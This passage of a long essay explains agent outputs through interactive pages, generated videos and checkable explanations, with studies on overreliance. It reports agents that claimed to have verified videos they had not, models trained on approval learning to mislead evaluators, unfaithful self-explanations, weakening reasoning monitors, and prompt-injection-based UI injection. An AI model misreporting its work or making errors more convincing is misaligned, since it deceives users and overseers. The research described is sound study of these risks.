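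*ReLay* (2026) tested 50 people's comprehension, scored out of 12, with two kinds of summary. Each person used a fixed summary written by a person and an interactive one that let them ask a model questions. People who exchanged more messages with the model did not gain significantly more from the interactive version (a correlation of 0.14, p = 0.37). Longer messages made no significant difference either. With only 50 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. The interactive summaries were also shorter and written by AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of interaction. The results still suggest that the amount of clicking or asking is a poor measure of learning.

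*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports a more positive result from testing an interactive tool that explains the inner workings of language models. Eighteen computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the tool's pages. The experts got everything right, students with some experience got 98%, and the novices also scored highly. The researchers conclude that the tool helped lower the barriers for beginners. That is possible, but the questions may have been easy, and comparing novices with experts doesn't show what the novices would have learned from a good page of text.

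*PatchLens* (2026) has a better design for studying one part of the problem, the gap between what people understand and what they think they understand. The study randomly assigned people to one of two interactive tools about how language models generate text, then measured both. This gap matters for the shop's owner, who may come away from a slider confident but wrong. However, the study made both tools interactive so that interactivity wouldn't explain any difference between them. It can therefore show which content works better, but not whether either tool works better than a written explanation.

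An experiment to test Karpathy's ranking would give randomly chosen readers the same facts as plain text, a diagram or an interactive page, then ask them to solve a new problem. The owner, for example, might have to predict what happens when the payment server slows down and 5% of answers take longer than 2 seconds. The correct answer would be 500 double charges a day. A second version of the experiment should include an error to see which readers notice it. Until someone runs the experiment, the case for ranking interactive pages above diagrams rests mainly on what people like and on the sensible idea that some questions are about what happens when a number changes.

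### Costs and risks

A page takes longer to generate than a paragraph. Leviathan and colleagues report waits of a minute or two, which they could roughly halve by letting people start using the page before it finished loading. In Chen and colleagues' system, repeatedly improving the page took up to several minutes. Ten rounds of correction at a minute or two each would mean 10 to 20 minutes of waiting, plus the time spent trying each version. Current models may be faster, but a question with a one-sentence answer still doesn't need a page.

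Versions of a page are also harder to compare than drafts of a text report, where a standard comparison program highlights the changed sentences. Two versions of a page may differ in hundreds of lines because the model rearranged the layout, while the only change that matters is that 0.01 has become 0. Keeping the data and formula together at the top of the script makes such a change easier to find. The owner should repeat all the tests after each revision, even one meant only to change the colours.

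Chen and colleagues warn that generated interfaces may create barriers for people who rely on assistive technology. For example, a program that reads the screen aloud to a blind reader can announce an ordinary browser slider and its value, but may have nothing to read if the model has drawn the slider as a picture. It helps to ask for standard controls, full keyboard access and a table with the same results as the chart.

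People often open generated pages without thinking enough about security. A page may load code from someone else's server. Leviathan and colleagues' sample instructions have the model load Tailwind, a popular styling tool, from the internet. Many ordinary websites do the same, but the page may look broken offline, and the outside code runs alongside any data the page contains. If that code were malicious, or if the model wrote a careless script, the page could send the data out. The payment page needs only a list of answer times, so the model should leave out names, email addresses and card details.

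Opening the file offline shows whether the page depends on outside code, but not what the page will do once the connection returns. The network panel in a browser's developer tools lists what a page loads and sends. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes how companies can confine generated HTML to a sandboxed frame, where the browser limits what the code can do. It also warns of UI injection, an attack that begins with prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads) and reaches the user through the interface. A sandbox limits the damage from such an attack but doesn't correct false numbers on the page.

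A polished page makes a false number more convincing. When Chen and colleagues asked raters to explain their choices, the raters favoured the generated page in 86.5% of comments about credibility and professionalism. Many found the page more authoritative even though they thought both answers were reasonable. The researchers warn that this could lead to overconfidence when the content is wrong. Newer models may increase the risk because they make fewer obvious errors, such as a broken button, that would make people suspicious. In Google's tests on the LMArena prompts, 60% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an old, small model, had errors, compared with none from Gemini 3. A page that works smoothly can still contain the wrong formula without any visible sign of it.

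### What chat products do by default

Many people now get interactive answers without asking for HTML. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* describes one such feature, which is on by default on every plan. Claude adds a visual when one seems useful or when the user asks. The visuals appear within the conversation and may change or disappear as it continues. Anthropic contrasts them with artifacts, which are permanent documents and tools that users can download or share.

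Google introduced a similar feature in April 2026. According to Google's *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026), users can ask Gemini to "show me" or "help me visualize" an idea. In a simulation of the Moon's orbit, they can set gravity and starting speed with sliders or type in exact numbers, which makes it much easier to test known cases. By August, Google (2026) had also made the feature available to organisations, on by default. The full-page version from the November 2025 research is a separate feature, which Google calls "dynamic view" and lists as experimental (*Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*).

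OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (March 2026) introduced interactive modules for an initial, fixed list of more than 70 topics, including compound interest and Ohm's law. OpenAI cited comments from students, parents and teachers in early testing in support of the modules, and described research on how AI affects learning as "still taking shape".

OpenAI launched GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 8 October (Moon, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, 2026), less than a week after Karpathy's post. Its Intelligent UI feature adds visual and interactive content to answers on any suitable subject. Answers can include graphics, buttons, forms, charts and custom tools such as calculators (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, 2026). The kind of output Karpathy advised people to ask for was quickly becoming standard in the most popular chatbot, even for people who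 don't pay.

These defaults save effort, but the product determines what the reader can change. An automatic answer about the double charges might include a slider for the time limit but no checkbox for the unique label, so the owner would look for the best limit and miss the better fix. Asking for a separate HTML file takes longer but gives the owner something to inspect, test and send to the shop's programmer.

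### Throwaway software

The prices in Google's study support Karpathy's claim that throwaway software is now worth making. A small shop owner would not pay a developer over $100 to answer one question about a time limit. But if a model can make the page in two minutes, the page is worth having even if the owner uses it only once.

Checking a page has not become easier to the same extent as making one, and the owner has to do all the testing for a single use. The five tests above might take a few minutes, which is reasonable before changing how the shop charges people's cards but a waste of time for a page that helps to choose a restaurant.

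Most pages of this kind should be thrown away. Once the shop's program attaches a unique label to each payment, the owner no longer needs the slider to choose a time limit that prevents double charges. A page is worth keeping if the same question will come up again, if other people will use it, or if someone may later have to justify a decision that relied on it. The shop's programmer might keep this one for another shop that can't use labels yet.

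A saved page can keep working after its data goes out of date, so it should include the date, the source of the data and the tests it passed. Otherwise, someone may open it next spring, see 300 double charges a day and look for a fault that the shop fixed months ago. Another option is to save only the prompt and ask for a new page later, but the model may write a different formula, so the new page has to pass the same tests.

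## Asking for an explainer video

A web page works best for a reader who knows what to change. The shop's owner can find the better fix by ticking the box for the unique label, but may never think to do so. In a video, the model chooses what to show and in what order. Video also suits the double charges because the fault depends on timing.

Karpathy said that explainer videos, his favourite form, were only starting to work. To follow his sample prompt, the model has to write a script, plan the scenes, write and run animation code, get the narration from a speech service, match the voice to the picture and check the result.

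### Script and scenes

At 150 spoken words a minute, a one-minute video needs a script of about 150 words. Four scenes are enough for the payment example.

| Scene | What the narrator explains | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Normal payment | The server charges the card and answers within 1 second | One request, one charge and one answer, with a running clock |
| Slow answer | The server has charged the card, but its answer takes 3 seconds | The clock passes 2 seconds, a second request leaves and a second charge appears |
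| Longer limit | A 4-second limit copes with this answer, but not with one that takes 5 seconds | One charge in the first case and two in the second |
| Unique label | The server finds the label in its records and rejects the repeat | The second request stops at the server, and the card has one charge |

A model that wrote its script from the agent's report would probably stop halfway through the third scene, where the longer limit seems to work. The narrator would need only four seconds to say "A time limit of 4 seconds stops the double charges", and the video would move on before the owner could question it. The cheapest time to catch this mistake is before any animation exists, so it helps to ask for the script first:

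> Make a one-minute video in the style of 3Blue1Brown that explains to the owner of a small online shop why one payment can charge a card twice. Use about 150 words of narration. Work from the program's code and the payment server's records, not from the conclusion of your report. For each fix, show a case where it works and, if there is one, a case where it fails. Let me approve the script and scene plan before you write any code. With the video, give me the script, the code and a timestamped transcript.

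The prompt specifies the viewer because models are poor at tailoring a lesson to a particular person. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) judged generated teaching videos partly on how well they suited a specified learner. The systems handled the content well but were far weaker at presenting it and adapting it to the learner.

### Manim code

Manim is a library for Python, a common programming language. A Manim program creates objects such as text, dots and formulas, places them on the screen and lists their movements in order. Manim then renders the video, which means it calculates every frame and joins the frames together. The start of the second scene might look like this:

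```
from manim import *

class SlowAnswer(Scene):
    def construct(self):
        program = Text("Shop's program").shift(LEFT * 4)
        server = Text("Payment server").shift(RIGHT * 4)
        request = Dot().next_to(program, DOWN)
        self.play(FadeIn(program, server, request))
        self.play(request.animate.next_to(server, DOWN), run_time=1)
        self.wait(2)
```

The program puts one label on each side, moves a dot from the first label to the other in one second, and then leaves the picture still for two seconds.

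The most obvious failure is code that doesn't run. Most of the failed videos in *TheoremExplainAgent* (Ku, Chong and colleagues, 2025) involved Manim functions, properties or image files that don't exist. The second most common problem was mistakes in LaTeX, the language Manim uses to typeset formulas. In an example from *ALGOGEN* (2026), a model wrote code that tried to read the "shape" of a Manim table, a property that belongs to tables of numbers in a different Python library. In another case, the code was valid but contained more than 1,000 fade-ins, and rendering exceeded a 20-minute limit.

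Manim also has two versions, Sanderson's own and a community edition, and code for one often fails in the other. *ManiBench* (2026) documents 145 incompatibilities between them. The best model it tested rendered only two thirds of its 12 problems.

One possible remedy is to give the model Manim's documentation, and *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (2026) describes a system that consults it before writing code. Ku and colleagues had mixed results with this approach. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 2.1% to 14.6%, but lowered that of o3-mini, a much stronger model at this task, from 93.8% to 82.1%. The search often returned passages that were too general or irrelevant.

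Code that runs can still produce a bad picture. *See Before You Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists objects that run off the screen, overlap, stay behind from an earlier scene or have the wrong size. The movement between two good layouts can also go wrong. In the payment video, a second request and a late answer that travel along the same line would collide in the middle, even though each starts and ends in an empty space.

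### Matching the voice to the picture

The model can't predict the exact length of a recording from a speech service such as ElevenLabs. Suppose the script has ten sentences and the model allows 5 seconds for each, but the voice takes 5.5. By the start of the tenth sentence, the picture is 4.5 seconds ahead (9 × 0.5). The second charge could appear while the narrator is still talking about the first, and the owner would connect the words with the wrong event.

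The picture can also lag behind the words. *DATAREEL* (2026) tested short animated videos about data and found that some animations started much later than their subtitles.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EcoVid*, fixed this by having the model attach each movement to a sentence instead of a time. Once the recording exists, their program measures when each sentence starts and ends, then calculates the time of the movement:

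time = start + *φ* × (end − start),

where *φ* is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the position within the sentence. If a sentence runs from 12 to 18 seconds, a movement at *φ* = 0.5 begins at 15 seconds. If a slower voice reads the same sentence from 14 to 22 seconds, the movement shifts to 18 seconds and nobody has to edit the code. With this method, voice and picture matched for 96.1% of the running time. Systems without it managed between 52% and 68.5%, and their videos often ended on a frozen picture.

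### Checking the frames

Most systems have a model look at still frames from the finished video and then revise the code. Eight evenly spaced frames from a four-minute video are 30 seconds apart, so a collision that lasts 2 seconds has about a 1 in 15 chance of appearing in one of them.

Yan and colleagues check the objects' positions instead. Their program draws an invisible box around each object and divides the area that two boxes share by the area of the smaller box. A result of 0.5 means half of the smaller box overlaps the other. Running this check eight times a second caught 94.1% of the layout faults that a slower, more thorough check found, while a model looking at stills caught 34.2%.

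A model can find a fault in a video and still fail to fix it. *ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026) describes a model that moved a list down because a progress bar overlapped it, which pushed the list off the bottom of the screen. The next revision moved the list back up, and the overlap returned.

Position checks can't detect a misleading animation beside a correct formula. The payment video might show "10,000 × 0.03 = 300" while a dot travels halfway to the server and vanishes. That animation shows a lost request, so the owner would learn the correct number of double charges but misunderstand their cause.

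An animation can also expose an error that is hard to see in text. When Ku and colleagues asked a model to explain chain codes, which describe an outline as a series of numbered directions, its text answer was wrong but gave no clue to the cause. In the video, misplaced arrows showed that the model had misread the directions. This is a single case, and the video only helps a viewer who knows where the arrows should point.

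### Video generators

Video generators such as Google's Veo 3 produce pixels directly, as image generators do. They are much better than Manim at making a street or a face, but much worse at exact labels and formulas. Chen, Lin and Shou (2025) found in *Code2Video* that Veo 3's mathematics lessons had blurred or corrupted text and drifting pictures.

Longer lessons need several shots, and details can change between them. *EduStory* (2026) reports that an object or formula changed from one shot to the next 41% of the time when a small generator had only a long prompt to follow. Adding a planning step reduced this to 33%. That generator dates from 2024, and newer ones are better. But Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVideoBench*, still judged in October that such models couldn't reliably produce exact formulas, correct charts or narration in step with events. Code is the better choice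 for the payment video, as it is for the diagram, because someone can inspect it.

### The first research systems

Ku and colleagues built TheoremExplainAgent, a system with two agents. One plans the scenes and writes the narration, and the other writes Manim code and has up to five attempts to get it running. The researchers tested the system on 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. It made videos of up to 10 minutes, while models without the planning stage reached only about 20 seconds.

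Other models then scored the finished videos from 0 to 1. Videos by o3-mini averaged 0.77, the same as ten human-made videos from YouTube, though the human-made videos scored clearly higher for layout (0.73 against 0.61). The scores for accuracy and depth hardly matched people's ratings (a correlation of 0.14), so the equal averages are weak evidence that the explanations were equally good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.79, but it completed only 2.1% of its videos, so that average comes from about five of them.

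Code2Video adds a third agent that reviews the picture. The system divides the screen into a grid of 36 cells, so the reviewer can move a label to a named cell instead of guessing coordinates. The test used the topics of 117 videos by 3Blue1Brown. The system took about 14 minutes per video with Claude Opus 4.1.

Its most interesting test is a quiz called TeachQuiz, in which a model plays the student. The researchers tell the model to act as if it didn't know the topic, then have it take the quiz before and after watching the video. The score is the improvement. The paper's headline gain of 40% is actually more than 40 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.1, for example, the score rose from 40 for code written in one go to 86 for the full system. The test's weakness is that the model is only pretending not to know the topic and may use what it already knows.

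Chen and colleagues also gave the quiz to people. Five groups, each with six middle school pupils and two undergraduates, watched one kind of video each. The table leaves out the fifth group, which watched Code2Video videos made with a different model.

| Video | Average length | Finished watching | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown | 16.9 minutes | 36.2% | 78.8 |
| Code2Video with Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 minutes | 64.0% | 80.3 |
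| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | 0.9 minutes | 15.0% | 56.6 |
| Veo 3 | 8 seconds | 46.8% | 8.0 |

The paper concludes that generated videos can outperform professional ones. Their lead was only 1.5 points between groups of eight people, which is far too small to support that. Most viewers of the 3Blue1Brown videos also didn't finish them, so the result may have more to do with how teenagers respond to 17-minute videos than with the quality of the explanations. People still ranked 3Blue1Brown first. Veo 3's videos were 8 seconds long, which is too short to realistically teach anything.

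The model student's scores ranked the videos differently from the human students' scores, probably because a model doesn't get bored. The model scored 97.1 after the 3Blue1Brown videos and 86 after Code2Video's. It also gave Code2Video's layouts 90.6 out of 100, while people gave them 60.2 because even a brief overlap bothered them.

### Newer systems

Li and colleagues retested both 2025 systems with a newer model, GPT-5.4, alongside their own system, OmniManim, which plans where each object will be before writing any code. Every method could repair its code once. The scores for layout, accuracy and clarity run from 0 to 1.

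| Method | Videos rendered | Layout | Accuracy | Clarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 93.4% | 0.778 | 0.612 | 0.642 | 108 s |
| Code2Video | 92.3% | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.712 | 148 s |
| TheoremExplainAgent | 95.1% | 0.861 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 206 s |
| OmniManim | 98.6% | 0.931 | 0.836 | 0.730 | 72 s |

GPT-5.4 was slightly better at rendering videos and arranging the screen without Code2Video, so the software no longer helped with either. The planning still improved accuracy and clarity. Someone asking a current model for a video can therefore probably skip the elaborate software, but should still insist on a scene plan.

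Yan and colleagues also reran the two older systems with Qwen3.8-Max. A layout fault appeared in 9.1% of TheoremExplainAgent's still frames and 13.3% of Code2Video's, compared with 2.8% of EcoVid's. EcoVid took about 10 minutes and cost $0.21 per video. These figures are for Manim, where EcoVid did best. With Remotion, a tool that makes videos from web code, 5.8% of its frames had faults, and it cost 28% less than an ordinary agent, compared with the 57% saving given in the paper's summary.

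Small models can make explainer videos too. Liang and Liao recorded how a larger model corrected its animations, then trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer, on those corrections. Inside Code2Video, the small model completed 107 of 117 videos with this training and 19 without it. Quality improved much less than reliability. In the last stage of training, the share of short animations that rendered rose from 88.6% to 96.6% on one test, while their quality rose from 2.89 to 2.94 out of 5.

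The test closest to Karpathy's advice is VibeVideoBench, which used ordinary agents such as Claude Code with no special video system. Diao and colleagues gave nine agents 239 tasks, including lessons and explainers of research papers, with an hour for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered every video and met all the core requirements in 76.3% of tasks, compared with 74.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The Opus figure is only a rough guide because it is the average of widely different scores from three panels of AI judges: 51.9%, 83.7% and 93.3%.

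In 224 of the 2,151 attempts, the agent produced no playable video. Three quarters of these failures happened because the final rendering started too late, ran too slowly or never started. One agent had a finished video but started compressing it again a minute before the deadline and left a broken file. Opus avoided this by making a complete version early and improving only copies of it, which is sensible to request in a prompt.

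The agents chose Manim in only 8 attempts and usually wrote their own drawing code. Anyone who wants Manim, perhaps because a colleague can edit it, has to ask for it. The average cost per video ranged from $0.32 to $15.38 at list prices. The agents' claims to have checked their videos also deserve suspicion. GPT-6 Astra made 14 videos that broke the technical requirements and claimed to have verified 10 of them.

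### Jin's reply and tools for documents

In reply to Karpathy's post, the AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin said that no AI can yet make a video like Karpathy's. That still seems right. Karpathy's lectures can last for hours, while the longest video required in VibeVideoBench is 15 minutes, and the best agents miss a core requirement in about a quarter of tasks. None of these tests compares a current model with Karpathy, though, and the shop's owner doesn't need a lecture of that standard, only a plain one-minute animation with the right arrows.

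Several tools make explainer videos from a document or a topic. *Manimator* (2025) describes a tool that turns a PDF research paper into a Manim video. Google's NotebookLM makes narrated slide videos from a user's own documents. The free tool anything2explainer needs only a topic, but in Yan and colleagues' test each video took 55 minutes and cost $3.37, and 21.3% of the still frames had a layout fault. An agent that can read a PDF and run code can do the same without a separate product.

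### What people learn from videos

Researchers run many tests of generated videos without asking viewers any questions. In *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (2026), one model scored single frames, another scored the script, and people did a separate evaluation. Neither model's score would change if the narration ran ten seconds ahead of the picture. *VisualTalk-Bench* (2026) does test whether the narration refers to the right part of the picture at the right time.

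Studies with human learners are fairly encouraging. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) reports an experiment in which 447 people took a management lesson from a video made by AI or by a human instructor. The two groups had equivalent test results, though people liked the human version slightly more. *The Reel Deal* (2025) found better comprehension with short generated videos, and learners valued the sense of control. The paper warns that novelty may explain part of the good experience. Neither result shows that the shop's owner would learn more from a video than from a good page of text.

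Viewer control matters because a video normally sets the pace, and good layout matters more than it does on a page for the same reason. Experiments on segmenting, or dividing a lesson into short parts that the learner starts one at a time, generally find that it helps people remember and apply the material. The payment video could stop after each scene and wait for a click.

A clear video can still fail to change a viewer's mind. Derek Muller, who makes the science channel Veritasium, studied this in physics teaching. Students found a clear explanation easy to follow and felt more confident afterwards, but many kept their original misconception. They seemed to hear what they already believed. Students learned more from videos that first presented the misconception and then showed why it was wrong, though these videos took more effort to watch.

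The owner probably makes the same mistake that is built into the program, assuming that no answer means the request was lost. A smooth video about unique labels might never correct that assumption. A better script would begin, "It looks as if the request was lost", and then show the charge already on the card. Models may not write it this way unless asked, because a request for a clear explanation can lead them to leave the mistake out.

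### The time a video takes

A 600-word script takes 4 minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, but 2.5 minutes to read at 240. Watching the video takes the owner 1.5 minutes longer than reading the script, plus about 10 minutes of waiting while the system makes it. Playing the video at 1.6 times normal speed saves the 1.5 minutes, but also speeds up the animation.

The animation is worth that time only if it shows something the owner would otherwise struggle to work out. Watching the video is slower than reading text that is clear the first time, but once the video exists, it is quicker than reading the text twice, which takes 5 minutes. Showing the clock pass 2 seconds while the answer is still travelling might be worth the time because the viewer sees both events at once, but having a narrator read a list of fixes from the screen is not. Similarly, a checklist in *PedaCo-Gen* (2026) covers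 whether the narration explains the graphics instead of reading out the text.

The owner can combine video and text. A one-minute animation of the repeated charge would use 150 of the 600 words, and the other 450 would take just under 2 minutes to read. The total is about 2 minutes and 53 seconds, only 23 seconds longer than the text alone.

### Searching, quoting and correcting

The owner can search a report for "4 seconds" and find every mention at once. To find them in a video, the owner has to drag the playback bar around, unless it has a timestamped transcript. Even a transcript misses anything shown only on screen, such as a second charge that the narrator never mentions.

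Quoting a video is awkward for the same reason. If the owner wants to ask the shop's programmer about one claim in a report, they can copy the sentence in a few seconds. If the claim is in a video, they have to send the file with a timestamp, write out the words and perhaps add a screenshot. The programmer then has to watch the part before the claim to understand what the dots mean.

Corrections take the most work. In a report, the owner can change "stops the double charges" to "reduces the double charges from 300 to 100 a day" by editing one line. In the video, someone has to record the new sentence, and because it is longer, every later movement has to shift. A scene that showed one charge now has to show two. If the scenes are separate files and the movements are timed to the sentences, as in EcoVid, the model can redo one scene and shift the rest automatically. If the owner has kept only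 the finished video, someone has to make it again from the beginning.

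## Checking that an explanation is true and understood

Karpathy ranked his four forms by how easily people take them in, but his post gives no way to check an explanation. Before acting on an explanation, a reader needs to know whether the original output is right, whether the explanation is faithful to it, and whether they have understood the explanation. A faithful explanation has the same meaning as the original output and leaves out nothing that matters.

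In the payment example, the plain-English version of the agent's report ends with "A time limit of 4 seconds stops the double charges." The three questions have different answers.

| Question | How the owner can find out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's report right? | Look up the answer times in the payment server's records | No, 100 customers a day would still pay twice |
| Is the plainer version faithful to the report? | Compare the two texts | Yes, both make the same claim |
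| Has the owner understood it? | Ask the owner how many double charges to expect with the new limit | Yes, the owner expects none |

The owner has understood the explanation and is about to make the wrong decision because of it. A muddled report might have been safer, because the owner would probably have asked the shop's programmer about it.

A rewrite can also be right but unfaithful. If the model that rewrites the report notices the mistake and changes the last sentence to "reduces the double charges to 100 a day" without saying so, the owner would make a better decision. But the false sentence would stay in the agent's report, where the programmer may rely on it next month. A model that finds a mistake should point it out separately.

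### Why people accept wrong answers

Listeners often suspect that a person who explains something badly doesn't know the subject well, but this clue is much less useful with models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that models can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which makes errors hard to detect.

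Adding an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), before chatbots were common. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as people working alone recommended an answer and displayed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for a test answer.

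The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people averaged 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when they also saw why the AI had chosen its answer. Explaining the recommended answer helped people on the beer reviews and law questions when the AI was right, but hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious enough for people to learn to distrust it.

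Language models have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from an invented model called Theta. People agreed with Theta's wrong answers 78.2% of the time when it gave no explanation and 82.8% of the time when it gave one. Both figures are high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.

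The explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% after a wrong answer with one. In a preliminary study, one participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

However, explanations helped more with right answers than they hurt with wrong ones. Agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2%, a gain of 11 percentage points, compared with a loss of 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If *p* is the share of answers the model gets right, explanations improve people's overall accuracy when

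11 × *p* > 4.6 × (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.3. Current models do far better than that on most questions, so asking for an explanation probably helps on average. This is little comfort to the shop's owner, whose one report is wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates who knew some science but couldn't reliably solve them. Each person judged whether eight answers from a model were correct, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

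| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones. This gap grew to 16 points with a one-sided explanation, and to about 21 points with either the full reasoning or the arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right from wrong. The full reasoning also hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers, contrary to the abstract's claim that it made them accept answers whether or not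 they were right.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, which is what the owner needs. But each group had only 25 people, so every figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgements, and the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to roughly seven of them. The result is promising but needs a larger trial.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to withhold an answer when AI advice was available, even though the advice was usually wrong and they were paid for accuracy. For the owner, "I don't know" would be a good result, because it leads to a conversation with the programmer.

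### Training on human approval

Companies often train language models on people's ratings of answers. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of convincing mistakes, the language model can get a higher score by making its mistakes more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long story or 10 minutes to judge a program. One version of the training hardly made the models more accurate, but evaluators then accepted wrong answers about the stories 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%, and accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often.

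The evaluators wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Some wrong programs therefore passed all the evaluators' tests, just as the 4-second limit in the payment example passed the agent's test with a 3-second answer.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the stories at all. Under these conditions, the language model could only learn to make its answers sound correct.

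They fixed these problems in one of the story experiments, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and its scores no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short too.

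Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how misleading today's assistants are. The critics still accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Their corrected version of the experiment suggests that the risk of being misled is greatest when neither the model nor the person scoring it has the facts. Someone rating an explanation of a subject they don't understand is in much the same position as that scorer.

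### Explanations of how a model reached its answer

The owner may also ask the agent why it recommended 4 seconds. The reply is a new output, not a record of how the agent reached its result. The agent might say it chose 4 seconds after studying the slow answers, when it had only doubled the old limit. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful too, meaning that it doesn't match the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful in this sense even if it matches the report perfectly.

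Readers are bad at noticing whether an explanation describes how a model actually reached its answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one model produced the answers, and a second model that had no part in producing them wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards. People rated 83.0% of these explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answers, but only 56.5% of the first model's own written reasoning. Palod and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones when they saw each kind separately.

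A model's written reasoning isn't a dependable record either. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) reviews evidence that models may not follow their own stated reasons, and that a convincing but misleading reason sometimes makes people abandon a correct answer. Developers often have a second AI system monitor an agent by reading its reasoning and reviewing its actions. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

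The log of the agent's commands and their results is much better evidence of what the agent did than its later explanation. The log would contain a single test with a 3-second answer, whatever reason the agent gave for choosing the limit. The owner can't learn from the log why the agent chose that test, but can still see that one test isn't enough.

### Overrating one's own understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand things, even when no AI is involved. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had shown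 them what they didn't know.

In 12 studies, Rozenblit and Keil examined what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People usually notice at once when they can't name a country's capital, but if they can picture a toilet's handle and tank, they may feel that they know how the parts work together.

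The illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people can work out how such a device works while looking at it, and mistake this for already knowing. Diagrams, sliders and animations also show the reader a mechanism, so they may create the same false confidence. The owner can follow every arrow in the payment diagram and still be unable to reproduce it an hour later. None of these studies used explanations from language models, but there is little reason to think people judge their own understanding better when a model has written the text.

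### Explanations built for checking

A clear explanation can help the reader find its mistakes, and researchers have tried to train models to write explanations that do this.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to answer school mathematics problems correctly, without rewarding readable solutions. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

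The researchers then turned the training into a game between a large model and a much smaller one that acts as a checker. The large model has two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the checker finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the checker finds convincing. The checker learns to tell right from wrong, and each new round adds solutions from earlier rounds to its training. A perfect outcome would have two properties:

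- Completeness: every helpful solution is correct, and the checker accepts it.
- Soundness: the checker rejects every wrong solution, including the most convincing ones the large model can write.

As the training rounds went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the checker used in training was only a small model. A checker with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well, but one as big as the large model didn't make the solutions easy to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that two similar models make similar mistakes, which the sneaky solutions can exploit more easily.

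This training also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions, and in a pilot study people became worse at spotting them. It lowers accuracy too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful model scored about 60% on the school problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right.

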